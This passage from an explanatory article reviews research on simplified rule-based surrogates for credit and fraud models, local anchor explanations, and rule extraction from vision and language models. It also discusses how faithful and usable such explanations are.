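Lumadjeng and colleagues measured predictive performance by PR-AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about the share of positive cases for a random one. They measured fidelity by Kendall's τ, which compares how the simplified form and the full equation rank the cases. τ is 1 if both put every pair in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The table gives PR-AUC first and fidelity in brackets.

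| Data | Random ranking | Full equation | Pruned | Directional rule | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 (0.85) | 0.642 (0.57) | 0.329 (0.21) | 0.300 (0.20) |
| Account fraud | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 (0.85) | 0.639 (0.83) | 0.333 (0.67) | 0.291 (0.66) |
| Credit default | 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 (0.82) | 0.381 (0.74) | 0.303 (0.38) | 0.334 (0.53) |
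| Card fraud | 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 (0.70) | 0.621 (0.61) | 0.018 (0.26) | 0.017 (0.41) |

Pruning barely reduced predictive accuracy. The directional rule for credit default predicted as well as the full equation, but it put about 13% of pairs in the opposite order, excluding ties. A bank could reasonably use this rule in place of the equation, but it would be harder to justify keeping the equation and presenting the rule as the reason for its decisions.

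The yes-or-no conditions reduced performance the most, partly because splitting at the median puts about half of all card payments on the risky side of each condition, when only one payment in 600 is fraudulent. Lumadjeng and colleagues chose fixed splits to isolate the effect of replacing exact values with conditions. Better cutoffs would probably improve performance, so the results do not show that every rule with yes-or-no conditions is this poor.

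They also derived a way to predict the fidelity of the directional rule before testing it. It depends on how unequal the powers are and how the features vary together. In the simplest case, with no pruning and with features whose logarithms are uncorrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the full and simplified log-scores is

*ρ* = (|β<sub>1</sub>| + … + |β<sub>m</sub>|) / √(*m* × (β<sub>1</sub>² + … + β<sub>m</sub>²))

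and if the features also follow a normal curve or a similar distribution, τ = (2/π) × arcsin *ρ*. With powers of 2 and 1, the predicted fidelity is 0.80. With powers of 10 and 1, it is only 0.56, because treating the two features equally changes the ranking much more. The full version of the formula was off by an average of 0.017 on three of the data sets. It failed on account fraud, where features such as the number of accounts sharing a device produced many ties.

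### Which simplified form did people prefer?

Lumadjeng and colleagues then showed 36 people the four simplified forms of two models, without saying how well each form predicted. They analysed the answers of 34, of whom 14 worked in finance or risk and 20 in AI research. For each form, between 92% and 100% of answers about how a feature affected the prediction were correct. Participants rated the directional rule, scorecard and tally as easier than the pruned equation.

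| Form preferred for practical use | Finance and risk | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% |
| Pruned equation | 14% | 10% |

The AI researchers mostly preferred the forms that had lost the most accuracy and fidelity. Most of the finance group's choices went to forms other than scorecards, even though lenders have used scorecards for decades. The sample is too small to establish a difference between the professions, but it suggests that a reader's preference is a poor guide to how well a rule describes the model, at least when nobody tells the reader the rule's fidelity. The comprehension question was also easy, because each form states the direction of every effect. People did not have to work out a prediction, which would have been hard with a rule that doesn't define "high".

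### Why not use the simple model itself?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when much is at stake, it is better to build a model people can understand from the start than to explain a black box. If a set of rules matched the model in every case, people could use the rules and discard the model. Otherwise, the rules misdescribe the model in some cases, and a reader who has only the rules can't tell which.

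A rule set with high average fidelity may still be wrong for many of the people who most need an explanation. Suppose a bank's model refuses 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, and the rule set agrees with the model on 95% of all applicants. All 500 disagreements could be refusals, in which case half of the rejected applicants would receive rules under which the bank should have approved them.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case more strongly. It expresses doubt that a black box is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision, and says that most people who use machine learning do not even try to build an interpretable model. One of its examples of risky practice is Google's decision, during the 2018 California wildfires, to replace the official air quality index with another company's proprietary model.

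The main reply to Rudin is that a complex model sometimes predicts better. In a rough comparison based on the results of Ramon and colleagues, the logistic regression was more accurate than the rules with grouped features on all eight data sets in the table. The gap ranged from under one percentage point (news posts and the small set of films) to nine points (supermarket purchases). Rudin's advice seems right when the gap is under a point, but when it is nine points, giving up the complex model could do more harm than explaining it imperfectly.

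This comparison is a little unfair to simple models, because the rules were trained to imitate the regression, not to predict the true outcomes. But Ramon and colleagues also cite earlier findings that simpler models lose accuracy on such data. They accept part of Rudin's argument, and advise checking that the black box outperforms a small tree or a short linear model before trying to explain it.

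Another reply is that a regulator, a journalist or a rejected applicant usually cannot replace the bank's model, and may learn something from a surrogate that matches the model's decisions 90% of the time. The surrogate could reveal, for example, that the model penalizes applicants from a certain district. This is a good reason to use surrogates for investigation, where someone can check a suspicion against the model afterwards, but a weaker reason to give a single applicant a rule as the explanation for a refusal.

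### Rules for one case at a time

A short rule can be more faithful if it does not have to describe the whole model. In 2018, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin proposed rules called anchors, each of which explains one prediction. An anchor is a set of conditions, all met by the case being explained, that almost guarantee the same output whatever the other features are. Its precision is how often the model gives that output when the conditions are met, and its coverage is the share of all cases that meet them. Their algorithm searches for the anchor with the largest coverage whose precision is above a set level, such as 95%.

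Suppose a bank's model refuses 3,000 of 10,000 applicants, and one of them asks why:

| Conditions | Applicants who meet them | Refused by the model | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income below 20,000 | 3,000 | 2,100 | 70% | 30% |
| … and no guarantor | 1,200 | 1,080 | 90% | 12% |
| … and a missed payment | 200 | 196 | 98% | 2% |

Only the last rule passes the 95% level, and it applies to 2% of applicants. It explains this refusal well, but it accounts for only 196 of the 3,000 refusals. The bank would need at least 16 such rules to account for all of them, and more if the rules overlapped. The short rule is precise because it leaves most of the model undescribed. Someone who reads it as a summary of the bank's policy could wrongly conclude that anyone with a guarantor is safe from refusal.

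Precision also depends on the cases used to measure it. The program usually creates these cases by altering the original one, and some may combine features in ways that never occur among real applicants.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to pictures in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to preserve a classification when a program erases all the others from the network's internal representation, and for the smallest sets whose removal changes the classification. For some pictures of ships, keeping only the concept "harbour" preserved the classification, which suggests that the network relied on the background.

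Twenty concepts can be kept or erased in about a million combinations. Canizales and colleagues avoid checking them all by assuming that restoring a concept never turns the network away from its original answer, which their tests support. They counted how often each explanation recurred and found that a few short ones covered a large majority of the pictures in a set. So explanations of single cases can sometimes add up to a short description of a larger group. But the researchers supply the list of concepts, and a second network, CLIP, translates them into the representation used by the network being explained. An error in that translation could make even a short explanation wrong.

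### The same answers for different reasons

The fidelity measures described so far compare outputs, and two models can give the same output for different reasons. If nearly everyone in one district has a low income, a rule based on district may match the outputs of a model that uses only income. The rule and the model will give different outputs for a high earner who moves into the district.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model, rather than a rule set, could stand in for another language model that outsiders cannot inspect. Eleven models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the researchers removed one sentence at a time to see how much each answer changed. For a typical pair, one model's confidence in "yes" explained 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of removing sentences on one model explained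 only 45% of the variation in the effects on the other.

Part of the agreement on answers arose because both models were often right. For one pair, the figure for answers fell from 66% to 42% or less when Chlenski and colleagues analyzed the questions separately by correct answer. When both models answered correctly, the gap between answers and reasons could reverse. High fidelity is therefore weak evidence of shared reasons if the rules and the model are both accurate, because accuracy alone produces much of the agreement.

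### Can rules describe a language model?

Researchers who can inspect a network's internals can build rules from its computations instead of fitting them to its outputs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did this with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They translated each network into a program that computes the same thing, then removed every part that made little difference to the output.

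For a network that had learned to find the most frequent character in a string, the first translation into a program had 16,201,616 lines, and the final program had three. Huang and colleagues counted a program as successful if it reproduced all of the network's predictions for at least 90% of inputs. Translation succeeded for networks whose learned method also worked on inputs longer than those in training, including nine of 14 that had learned artificial languages, and failed for the rest. The researchers think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program because its training data are so varied, though parts of it might.

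Each of the three lines can also be more complex than a simple condition. It can contain a large table of numbers or a function that the researchers have to interpret from examples.

Describing a real language model takes many rules. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. It gives rules for the model's features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that respond to certain kinds of text. A typical rule is that a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English". About 100 such rules described most of the features well.

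The researchers sampled 100 features from each of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that combine information from different words. At 100 rules each, these 14,400 features would need 1.44 million rules, which would still not cover the rest of the network. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules fitted them less well. The test was also fairly easy, because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that did not activate it at all.

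Rules that only list what must be present in the text also failed to describe some features. One feature responded to web addresses unless "twitter" had appeared in the text. Friedman and colleagues found signs of such exceptions in more than a quarter of features, even in the first layer, and a few features depended on how often a word occurred. Someone who looked only at examples that activate a feature would easily miss the exceptions.

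Rule sets for image networks can be much shorter if the conditions are complicated enough. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) presents 35 rules for finding abnormalities in pictures of the digestive tract. The rules reproduce the classifier's decisions exactly, and none has more than six conditions. But a typical condition is that part of the picture is highly similar to a stored example, and a large network computes the similarity. The paper places its rules within Miller's "7±2", but that range at best applies to the number of conditions in each rule, not to all 35 rules or to the meaning of "similar".

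A short rule may also depend on the rules around it. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives this rule from another image classifier: a picture shows a bathroom if the network detects no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. A garden has none of these either, so the rule makes sense only if the alternatives are limited or earlier rules have dealt with them.

A language model can also write the rules that explain it, in ordinary words. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that when a language model had to learn a concept from labelled objects, the rules it wrote were highly consistent with how it classified the objects. But the concepts were like "larger than a blue object", so the result is hard to extend to a judgement such as whether a request is harmful.

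Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, tried to describe two language models that make that judgement. Their program lists reasons for and against each decision, such as "weapon-making request" and "video game context". It keeps those that fit the words that influenced the model, then merges similar reasons into general rules. The rules' fidelity ranged from 57% to 98% across seven collections of text. Some of the highest figures came from collections of harmful requests. If the model called nearly all of these requests harmful, a rule that called everything harmful would also score well.

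Eighteen people then used either these rules or a decision tree based on single words to predict the model's verdict on ten requests. They were right 60% of the time with the rules and 58% with the tree, which was not a significant difference. Gajcin and colleagues conclude that their rules were faithful but hard to understand. However, on the collection used in this test, the rules had matched the two models in only 60% and 74% of cases, so people who understood the rules may still have made some of the wrong predictions.
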